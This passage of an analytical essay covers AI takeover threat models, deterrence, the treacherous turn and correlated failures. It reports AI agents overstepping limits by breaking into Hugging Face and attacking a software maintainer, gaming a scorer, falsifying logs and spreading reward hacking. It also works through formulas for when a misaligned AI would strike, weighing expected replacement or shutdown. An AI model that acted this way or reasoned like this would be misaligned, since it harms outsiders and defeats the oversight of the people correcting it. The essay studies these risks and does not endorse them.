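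Winter-Levy was least sure about cyberattacks on command networks. AI-assisted hackers might delay an order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to find the remaining weapons. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and states have backup systems that run on different software or none at all. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone.

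An attacker also can't test its malware on the real networks or practise sinking a whole submarine fleet, because either would look like the start of a war. A president would therefore have to risk the country on a system that nobody had tested in full. The attack would be a critical try, for much the same reasons that alignment might be one for AI developers.

Strategists disagree about the value of destroying most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90% of Russia's arsenal would achieve little, since the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. But US policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Leaders who act on that view might attack without being fully confident of destroying the whole arsenal, and the likely result would be a partial catastrophe in which both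 countries survive with terrible losses.

### When the attacker moves faster than the defender

Much of this argument assumes that defenders have time to respond. Winter-Levy said the critical question is whether AI turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. If it does, there will be periods when second-strike forces are vulnerable. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a mild precedent. The Navy was good at it because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all.

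A window could also open without rivals noticing. They would see a state filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not see software that got much more out of intelligence the state already collected. Lalwani allowed that a very fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Winter-Levy expected some obstacles to remain even then, because armies and governments adopt technology more slowly than laboratories invent it, and leaders would still hesitate to launch hundreds of warheads based on a new machine's assessment. These are good reasons to expect delay from a human government, but they are weaker if AI systems do the planning and the leaders trust them.

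In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reaches a more alarming conclusion without assuming an overnight jump. He argues that deterrence has survived because defeating it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, nobody can afford a shield. An AI that did most of the engineering could make satellites, underwater drones and interceptors far cheaper for the leading state, while its rival kept paying the old prices. Adding decoys and missiles would then cost the rival more than it cost the leading state to counter them.

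The weak point of this argument is the size of the saving. Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut military costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, but in his example of a reversed balance, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as cheap as the missile. In the accounts he examines from two rocket companies, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. Removing those costs would make rockets two or three times cheaper, so a tenfold saving also requires much cheaper production. Pimpale expects this because the parts in a $100,000 satellite sensor may cost only a few thousand dollars.

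Still, a state that AI had made rich enough might not need a favourable cost ratio. If its economy were ten times the size of its rival's, it could afford to spend several dollars for every dollar the rival spent. Pimpale and Winter-Levy therefore disagree largely about how big the gap gets and how long it lasts.

Deterrence could also hold and still do great damage. A government worried about its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack might let junior officers launch weapons or keep its missiles ready to launch faster, either of which makes an accidental war more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would fall in the middle of the harm scale, so failures of deterrence between states can increase the middle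 share as well as reduce it.

### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

Nuclear weapons protect a state that has already fallen behind. A government might instead try to stop a rival from pulling ahead in the first place. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage would deter the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The sabotage could range from covert interference, through open cyberattacks, to bombing data centres.

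In the contest formula, nuclear deterrence lowers k and sabotage narrows the spread of A/B. With k at 10, if sabotage cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.2, the middle share would rise from 17% to 73%.

It is unclear whether states could do this. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps with no obvious moment to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that rivals can't observe one another's progress well enough, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes a similar point about the scheme's assumptions. The scheme depends on there being some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it is too late.

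Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is such a level. They would set it at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs do AI research without human involvement. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They add that the data centres it needs are too large and too hot to hide easily underground. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact threshold, as the American threat to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons apparently does.

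But Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy as a reason why China might not dare to sabotage a US project. China's leaders understand the risk of nuclear war, but they may not believe that they risk being dominated if they do nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on AI, argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that MAIM works only if each side believes that the other takes superintelligence seriously and will act, and that states have rarely launched preventive strikes even when there was a strong case for them. North Korea, for example, built its bomb because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

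Sabotage may also achieve too little. Mowshowitz doubts that it would reliably delay a project by even a few months. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND objected that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make the state spend money on protection and steer it away from the most provocative methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly favours deterrence but warns that if projects become resistant to covert attack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

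*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that governments could make AI projects easier to watch and disrupt. Unless they do, sabotage looks like a fairly unreliable way to stop one state from getting far ahead. Like nuclear deterrence, it would also work least well if progress were very fast, because the gap between states would be largest and rivals would have the least time to notice and respond.

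### Whether deterrence would restrain an AI

A misaligned AI may not care about anything that nuclear retaliation threatens. Deterrence works on governments because they want their cities, territory and rule to survive. Pimpale's earlier essay, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that a threat to cities can't deter a terrorist or dictator who doesn't mind losing them, and the same would be true of many possible AIs. An AI may also be hard to target. If it has copies in data centres around the world, a state could destroy them only by attacking other countries and its own territory.

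However, as long as an AI depends on power stations and chip factories that people run, a nuclear war could destroy things it needs. The AI therefore has a reason to delay open conflict until it has replacements.

People have held back from using great power even when they might have won. For several years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons, and some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. Eisenhower later rejected such a war because there would not be enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets". It is unclear whether the early arsenal gave the United States a decisive advantage. One commenter on Grace's summary pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing most of its industry to the Germans.

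Bostrom argued that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage. Another commenter described a gamble with a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction, which the US government would almost certainly have refused. An AI with no aversion to risk and no moral rule against attacking might accept, if it valued the prize enough. The uncertainty about hidden submarines that would stop a president might therefore not stop an AI.

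Nuclear arsenals could even help an AI take over. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that states losing ground might hand launch decisions to AI, even though several governments recently promised not to. If an AI advised a government, as in Kokotajlo's scenario, that government's nuclear deterrent would also protect the AI.

Sabotage fits this problem better because it doesn't require the AI to fear anything. A successful attack on the project prevents the AI from existing. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would have reason to worry about an intelligence recursion, because it might produce something no state could control.

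Once a superhuman AI exists, whether it can gain a unilateral advantage depends mainly on how strong everyone else is. Carlsmith suggests preventing such an advantage by keeping power widely spread and continually improving defences. But stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, which people would then have to trust.

### What the holder wants

The contest formula measures who has control, but how good or bad that control is depends on the holder. A misaligned AI with a decisive advantage would pursue aims that its developers reject. People with the same advantage could do almost anything with it. Other governments fear that the holder would use its power to end their countries' existence as independent states, which *Demonstrating Restraint* calls trampling. The holder might instead disarm its rivals and otherwise leave them alone, or give the power away.

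The holder needn't be a single country either. According to Pimpale's earlier essay, a treaty organisation that ran all advanced AI research and could punish any country that broke away would give its joint leadership a decisive advantage. Such a body might govern well or badly, and its members might compromise on a future that none of them thinks is best.

Suppose a contest for the world always ends in total control, with a misaligned AI winning half the time and people the other half. Suppose also that a future under the AI is worth nothing, and that a future under people is equally likely to fall anywhere on the value scale. The probability of landing between the bottom and top tenths of the scale is then zero for control but 40% for value, and the probability of landing in the top tenth for value is only 5%.

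## Deception that stays hidden until it can succeed

The premise of hidden deception is that a misaligned AI will behave well until it can take over. Without this premise, an AI too weak to take over might get caught stealing money or sabotaging a project, and developers would learn that something was wrong while they could still retrain it or switch it off.

Bostrom described this as the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, developers sensibly judge AIs by their record. Early systems cause accidents because they are incompetent, so smarter systems really are safer at first, and people come to treat intelligence as a sign of safety. Eventually a misaligned AI becomes smart enough to realise that its developers would change or delete it if they knew its aims, so it cooperates, and it gets better at this as it gets smarter. People reward its good behaviour with more resources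 and freedom. Once it is too strong to stop, it strikes without warning.

*Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, gives two reasons why a weak AI would cooperate. It can't yet take what it wants by force, so it does better by trading. It also can't resist being shut down, so it has to look friendly. The second reason could disappear before the first. An AI that was hard to shut down but not yet able to take over might stop pretending too early, which would warn people.

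A treacherous turn can also happen without a plan to deceive. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. For years the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Honesty tests before that point would have found no deception, because the AI wasn't hiding anything.

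This premise removes intermediate outcomes by ruling out failed attempts. In the earlier example with three critical tries, intermediate outcomes had a probability of 21.7% because half of all failures were survivable. An AI that acts only when it can win never causes those survivable failures, or the small ones that would have shown developers what to fix.

A clean record also loses its value as evidence if misaligned AIs hide their aims until they can succeed. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that an AI is misaligned. If 90% of misaligned AIs would have visibly misbehaved by now, a clean record lowers that chance to about 2%. If none would have, it stays at 20%.

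### The sordid stumble

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them. He argued that, as people who lie a lot know, "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated" (quoted in *Treacherous Turn*).

Others made this objection more precise in a claim called the sordid stumble, which holds that an AI without the values people want will reveal this before it can convince them otherwise. On this view, the AI knows little about people at first. As it learns, it may try to lie to them, but its early lies will be bad and its developers will catch it. A treacherous turn instead requires the AI to become good at deception before it makes any revealing mistake, and then to make none until it can win.

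Goertzel's point about the web of lies is weaker than it looks when the AI is patient. Such an AI behaves almost exactly as an honest one would, so it has few lies to keep track of. It needs to know what people approve of, but any useful AI needs to know that too.

An AI could also learn to mislead people without first making a clumsy attempt. Suppose a company trains an AI to pick news stories that readers will label as unbiased. By trial and error, the AI finds that some readers will approve of twenty slanted stories if it adds one that is much more obviously slanted. It has been manipulating people from the start and gets better at it. But developers could probably catch this particular AI by testing it on simulated readers. It hasn't learned to hide its manipulation, so it would manipulate the simulated readers too.

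How developers respond to catching an AI in deception matters as much as whether they catch it. If they adjust the AI until they no longer detect deception, they may have removed its bad aims or trained it to lie better.

### When an AI would act

How long an AI would stay quiet depends on what it could gain and lose. Suppose that a successful takeover is worth G to the AI, that getting caught costs it C, and that staying quiet is worth zero. If its chance of success is p, then an attempt is worth

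pG − (1 − p)C.

Suppose an AI gains G if its attempt succeeds and loses C if it fails. If its chance of success is p, the expected value of acting is pG − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C/(G + C). With G = 1 and C = 4, the AI acts once its chance of success passes 80%. With G = 10 and C = 1, it acts once that chance passes about 9%.

The threshold also determines how often people would survive an attempt. If an AI's chances improve gradually and it acts as soon as they reach the threshold, the first AI fails one time in five and the second fails ten times in eleven. This is a problem for the premise, because the AIs in these arguments usually want something enormous, such as control of all the resources within reach, and a large G makes an AI willing to act on a low chance of success.

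Such an AI will stay quiet only if it expects a better opportunity later, which makes waiting worth more than zero. Suppose it expects a later attempt to have a 95% chance of success, and let s be the chance that it still exists with the same aims by then. Waiting is then worth W = s(0.95G − 0.05C), and the chance of success it needs before acting immediately rises to (C + W)/(G + C).

| Chance of lasting until the later opportunity | Threshold with G = 1, C = 4 | Threshold with G = 10, C = 1 |
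|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 52% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 18% |
| 0% | 80% | 9% |

An AI that is sure to last will wait for better odds, however ambitious it is. The more ambitious AI should act at an 18% chance of success if it has only a 10% chance of lasting.

This matters because AI companies keep replacing their models. A system that expects to be replaced soon by a newer model with different aims has little reason to wait. It also has less to lose from being shut down, since it would soon be retired anyway. If C in the first column fell from 4 to 0.1, the threshold in the bottom row would drop from 80% to 9%.

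Replacement would not have this effect if the AI expected its successors to share its goals. Bostrom pointed out that such an AI might not mind being shut down, and might even malfunction on purpose to give its engineers false reassurance about the next system.

An AI can also misjudge its chances. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success but will act only if it estimates that chance at 80% or more, and the errors in its estimates, measured in log-odds, have a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of its estimates will fall between 8% and 40%, and only about 0.3% will be high enough for it to act. But if 100 such AIs made independent estimates, there would be a 24% chance that at least one would act too early, and with 1,000 AIs the chance would be 94%. The first to act would have badly overestimated its chances and would usually fail.

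That calculation depends heavily on the AIs making mistakes independently, but a thousand copies of one model might all make the same mistake. A careful AI could also allow for its own errors by waiting for better odds. Still, the premise holds only if every misaligned AI that gets the chance to act is patient, judges its odds well and loses little by waiting.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning.

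OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises in which an agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data. Some of the exercises were impossible by accident. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them contacted one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

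The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would disqualify them for getting the answers by cheating. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

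This deception targeted a piece of software. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description.

Some of the agents' behaviour fits the threshold formula surprisingly well. Agents that thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway had nothing to lose, so C was close to zero. Other agents recruited them for risky experiments for that reason, and several of these experiments ended the volunteers' runs. But the volunteers were helping a group effort that would continue without them. An agent that cares about what happens after its run has a reason to be patient even if it expects to be replaced.

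### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 cases occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

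In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The misconduct began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The team found no resulting harm, but AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being alert.

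During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained its behaviour. They took the model's summary of its work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise, and let the model continue in a fully simulated setting. They also asked it directly whether an attack would do harm.

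After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They think the most likely explanation is motivated reasoning aimed at finishing the task. The model kept finding bad arguments that its target was fake, and its clearly bad arguments always favored that conclusion.

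The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because 89% of its runs included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

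GPT-5.5's perfect record is a small example of why good behaviour can mislead. When it held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did, which in the formula means that p was too low. The researchers infer that these models might attack more often where attacking is easier, an inference they could make only because the models wrote down their reasons.

The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and when they declined to attack, they mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside their task. They were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of samples. Better alignment and better recognition of tests would both lower the attack rate, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed. The rate would also fall if an AI were in the early stages of a treacherous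 turn, although nothing in the study shows that these models would attack if they thought nobody was testing them.

### Reading the evidence from failures people noticed

Both incidents were visible and survivable, which counts against the strongest form of the premise, since they show that capable AIs sometimes misbehave seriously before they could take over. But the incidents don't fit Bostrom's story well. The agents seem to have been trying to pass a test or finish a task, and there is little sign that they were holding back until they were more powerful.

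But investigators can only count the misconduct they find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much effort it can take to find even visible misconduct. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, which it discovered later while preparing transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as severe.

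This is fairly good evidence that similar break-ins are rare in those records. It is almost no evidence about an AI that is waiting until it can succeed, because the search looked for signs of internet access and such an AI would have done nothing unusual. In the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues similarly could not rule out more skilful falsification in the transcripts, since it would have been harder to detect. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period up to 13 July.

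Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, was badly shaken and wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expected that within about six months agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then recruit each new model and gradually gain control of the company's research. The "50%" is a personal impression, and there is no scale to check it against. The argument behind it is stronger. The agents hadn't tried hard to fool people, and Cotra thought they easily could have if they had cared about human investigators instead of a scorer. The next group might try to fool investigators, so this could be the last clear warning.

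### Whether warnings lead to correction

A warning shot is useful only if people respond to it well. The companion website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues in *Will there be warning shots?* that a clear warning may never come and that people may waste it if it does.

Its main comparison is with Apollo 1, whose crew died in a cabin fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft. They traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, changed the design, and later landed astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts. When an AI misbehaves, its developers can't trace the fault this way, so they retrain the system until the bad behaviour becomes rare.

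What outsiders know about the July incidents mostly supports this comparison. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and AISI's researchers lacked the training information they needed to explain what Mythos 5 did. METR has called for investigations that would try to trace misconduct to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AISI corrected its own part of the problem by tightening internet access and introducing live monitoring, which makes a repeat less likely in its tests but does not change the model's aims.

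People may also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster they survive. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would not give warnings, so any survivable disaster would come from a weaker AI. If a terrorist used one to make a biological weapon, companies could say the danger came from bad people and the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The COVID-19 pandemic did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory leak remained a possible cause. The United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Yudkowsky and Soares take some hope from the Iraq case, because it shows a shock can lead to a drastic policy if powerful people already want it.

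Later writing on warning shots has tried to identify which events would be effective. The event has to come early enough and shock people, and they have to blame AI for it and want less AI development, not more. A workable policy also has to be ready. A pandemic would shock people, but they might never learn that AI had helped to cause it. It would be easier to establish AI's role in a cyberattack that cut off fuel or water, but governments might well respond by buying more AI for defence.

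A more hopeful view is that AI systems' uneven abilities and frequent replacement make clumsy early attempts more likely than Bostrom's story suggests. Politicians may also act without first seeing a disaster, because AI threatens their own lives too. Governments understood how destructive nuclear weapons would be before anyone had detonated one. Both points seem reasonable, but the second assumes that politicians will accept an argument about a danger they haven't seen. People eager for a warning may make this harder if they exaggerate weak evidence and others stop listening.

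How much the response matters depends on how reckless the AIs are. Suppose misaligned AIs keep attempting a takeover until one succeeds or until people respond to a failure by fixing the problem for good. Let p be the chance that each attempt succeeds and r the chance that a failed attempt leads to such a fix. The overall chance of a takeover is then

p / (p + (1 − p)r).

If the cautious AI waits until it has an 80% chance of success, the chance of takeover is 80% with a perfect response to every failure and 98% with a response that works only one time in ten. If the reckless AI acts at a 9% chance of success, the same two responses give 9% and 50%. Hidden deception therefore matters mainly because it leaves even a good response with little effect on the chance of takeover.

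But visible failures lead to intermediate outcomes only if some of them do enormous damage or some fixes only partly work. Otherwise, the 50% case still ends in either a takeover or a lasting fix, even though ten out of eleven attempts fail.

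## Many AI systems failing together, quickly or slowly

The premises discussed so far are easiest to believe about a single AI. But the future may contain thousands of AI systems, run by rival companies and governments, with none strong enough to take over alone. When one went wrong, people could use the others to contain it. On this view, the world would suffer many partial failures and survive most of them.

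This objection works only if the systems fail at different times and for different reasons. Carlsmith, who defined the unilateral advantage, also describes three situations in which AIs could disempower humanity even though no AI could do it alone (*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*).

### Winning without a dominant AI

A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by working together and are able to coordinate to do so. Carlsmith thinks some group of AIs will probably have this advantage eventually if AI development continues unabated. The most likely way to restrain one very powerful AI is to use other powerful AIs to guard against it, and those AIs may then be strong enough to take over as a group.

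People could avoid this by relying less on AI agents as guards and more on tools whose behaviour they can verify, or on technologies that make defence easier than attack. They could also prevent the agents from communicating privately, since one AI can check another's work even if the two can't plot together. Carlsmith expects this to be useful against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, and much harder against AIs whose interactions people can't understand.

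AIs have a short-term correlation advantage when humanity would lose control if enough of them happened to grab power within a short period, each for its own reasons. They need not communicate, and could even be fighting one another. A shared cause could make them act within the same few weeks, though it would be a remote coincidence for them all to act at the same moment. A war or natural disaster, for example, might improve the odds for many AIs at once. One AI's visible attempt could also prompt others to act, because they might want to share the gains or might expect a crackdown if it failed. Cutting communication between AIs would not prevent this, so Carlsmith considers a correlation advantage harder to avoid than a coordination advantage.

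A long-term correlation advantage is the same situation spread over a longer period. The AIs' choices can be more loosely linked, but people have more time to respond. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping from a laboratory and copying itself onto servers in one country, and another later doing the same elsewhere. People may have regained full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but they may have to deal with both at once if it comes a few days after.

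A unilateral takeover requires only one AI to try, but the other three kinds require many, so their probability depends on how correlated the AIs' choices are.

### Ten sectors and a shared weakness

Suppose AI runs ten equally important sectors, such as electricity, finance and defence, and each has a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that none fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. That leaves about an 89% chance that some sectors fail but not all, which is what the objection predicts.

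The result changes if the sectors share a weakness. One way to model this is to treat the failure rate itself as unknown. Suppose it follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, which has an average of 20% but puts most of the probability close to 0% or 100%. The correlation between any two sectors is then 0.5, and learning that one has failed raises the chance that another fails from 20% to 60%. The chance that nothing fails is

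(0.8/1) × (1.8/2) × (2.8/3) × … × (9.8/10),

or about 54%. Replacing 0.8, 1.8 and so on with 0.2, 1.2 and so on gives the chance that everything fails, which is about 3%. The chance of a partial failure has dropped to 43%. The table adds a higher correlation from the same family of distributions and the case where all ten sectors stand or fall together.

| Correlation between sectors | None fail | One to four fail | Five to nine fail | All ten fail |
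|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 86% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 27% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 4% | 5% | 16% |
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

In every row, an average of two sectors fail. Correlation concentrates failures in fewer, worse cases without adding to the average, and makes it far more likely that no sector fails. Even with perfect correlation, the probability that all sectors fail can't exceed the probability that any given sector fails.

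Moderate correlation also makes large partial disasters more common. The chance that between five and nine sectors fail is about five times higher at a correlation of 0.5 than when sectors fail independently. If each failed sector counts as a tenth of the harm scale, the middle share stays above 5% until the correlation is nearly 0.95. The all-or-nothing argument therefore requires a much stronger claim than that the systems are correlated.

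However, the 20% limit on total failure disappears if one sector can bring down another. Hospitals need electricity, and power companies need working banks. Carlsmith quotes a scenario from Christiano in which a local shock makes a few automated systems fail. Their failure enlarges the disturbance, which pushes more systems into conditions they were not trained for, and frightened people make things worse. In a chain like this, each failure makes the next more likely, so the average number of failures also rises.

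### Whether similar systems turn together

Training a leading AI model is expensive, so companies tend to train one and adapt it to many uses. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. For example, a flaw in one base model could affect a bank and a government ministry on the same day.

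The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah debated whether this similarity would also produce a sudden collective betrayal. Hubinger argued that if the first advanced AI was deceptive and its developers didn't notice, later systems would probably be deceptive in the same way. Companies would copy the AI, adapt it without changing its basic aims, or use it to help build its successors. Even a new model might develop similar aims if developers kept the same training process. The deceptive systems could then wait for the best moment and act together, without the risk that systems with other aims would replace them.

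Shah replied that people should always ask in what respect the systems are similar. Two AIs can share an algorithm and still differ in alignment, because companies adapt them to different tasks with different data. Hubinger thought this adaptation would matter less for very general systems, since it would mostly specify which task they should do. Shah also noted that identical systems can have conflicting interests if each cares about what happens to itself.

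The larger dispute was about whether there would be warnings. Shah thought that a betrayal without any warning would require AIs as a group to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a takeover. If their abilities grew gradually, smaller deceptions should come first. People embezzle money even though they can't conquer the world, and Shah saw no reason to expect AIs to be different.

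A third participant answered that no jump was necessary, because AIs could get good at deceiving people and judging their own strength before they got good at taking over. Similarly, mutineers keep quiet until enough of the crew will join them, even if discontent grows gradually. Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but thought this mattered little because other serious incidents would probably come first. Assuming gradual progress and an unsolved alignment problem, Shah gave a 60% chance of a major incident, such as an AI secretly blowing up a building, and a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world.

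Recent evidence mostly supports Shah. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders far more often than Mythos 5.1, so two closely related models from one company can behave very differently. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted together, but long before they could have taken over. This evidence can't rule out a group of AIs that is waiting, for the same reason that a clean record can't rule out a single AI that is waiting.

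### Cheating that spreads between agents

AIs' behavior can also become correlated because they influence one another, even if each behaves well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

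Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. In follow-up experiments, Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

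In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even after it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They may have copied it because it worked. Every honest solution had failed the faulty test, so even a cheat labelled "rejected" showed other agents how to pass. Warnings were more effective than rejections, especially when they came early. After an honest agent had warned the team, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

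Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no submission carried a label. Vaid also planted honest agents. When these stayed silent, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after those three rounds was 12% instead of 30%.

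Cheating spread widely, but most agents in the networks still followed the rule. The share that cheated rose in every round and might have gone higher. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixture of models might therefore contain cheating that would spread through copies of a single model. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

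Cheating on a test is very different from trying to take over the world. These agents gained no money, computing power or freedom by cheating, and they didn't need to hide anything or have an aim that lasted beyond the task. Cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%.

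The experiments are more informative about how correlation arises. In one case Carlsmith describes, an AI's visible attempt to gain power leads others to try as well, without any agreement between them. Something similar happened in the experiments, on a much less dangerous task.

### Slow failure is not partial failure

All these failures could happen within days or weeks. AI could also weaken human control over decades. Even this slower loss could still become total, because a gradual process can pass through every intermediate level of control without stopping.

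Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The accumulative hypothesis is that it comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

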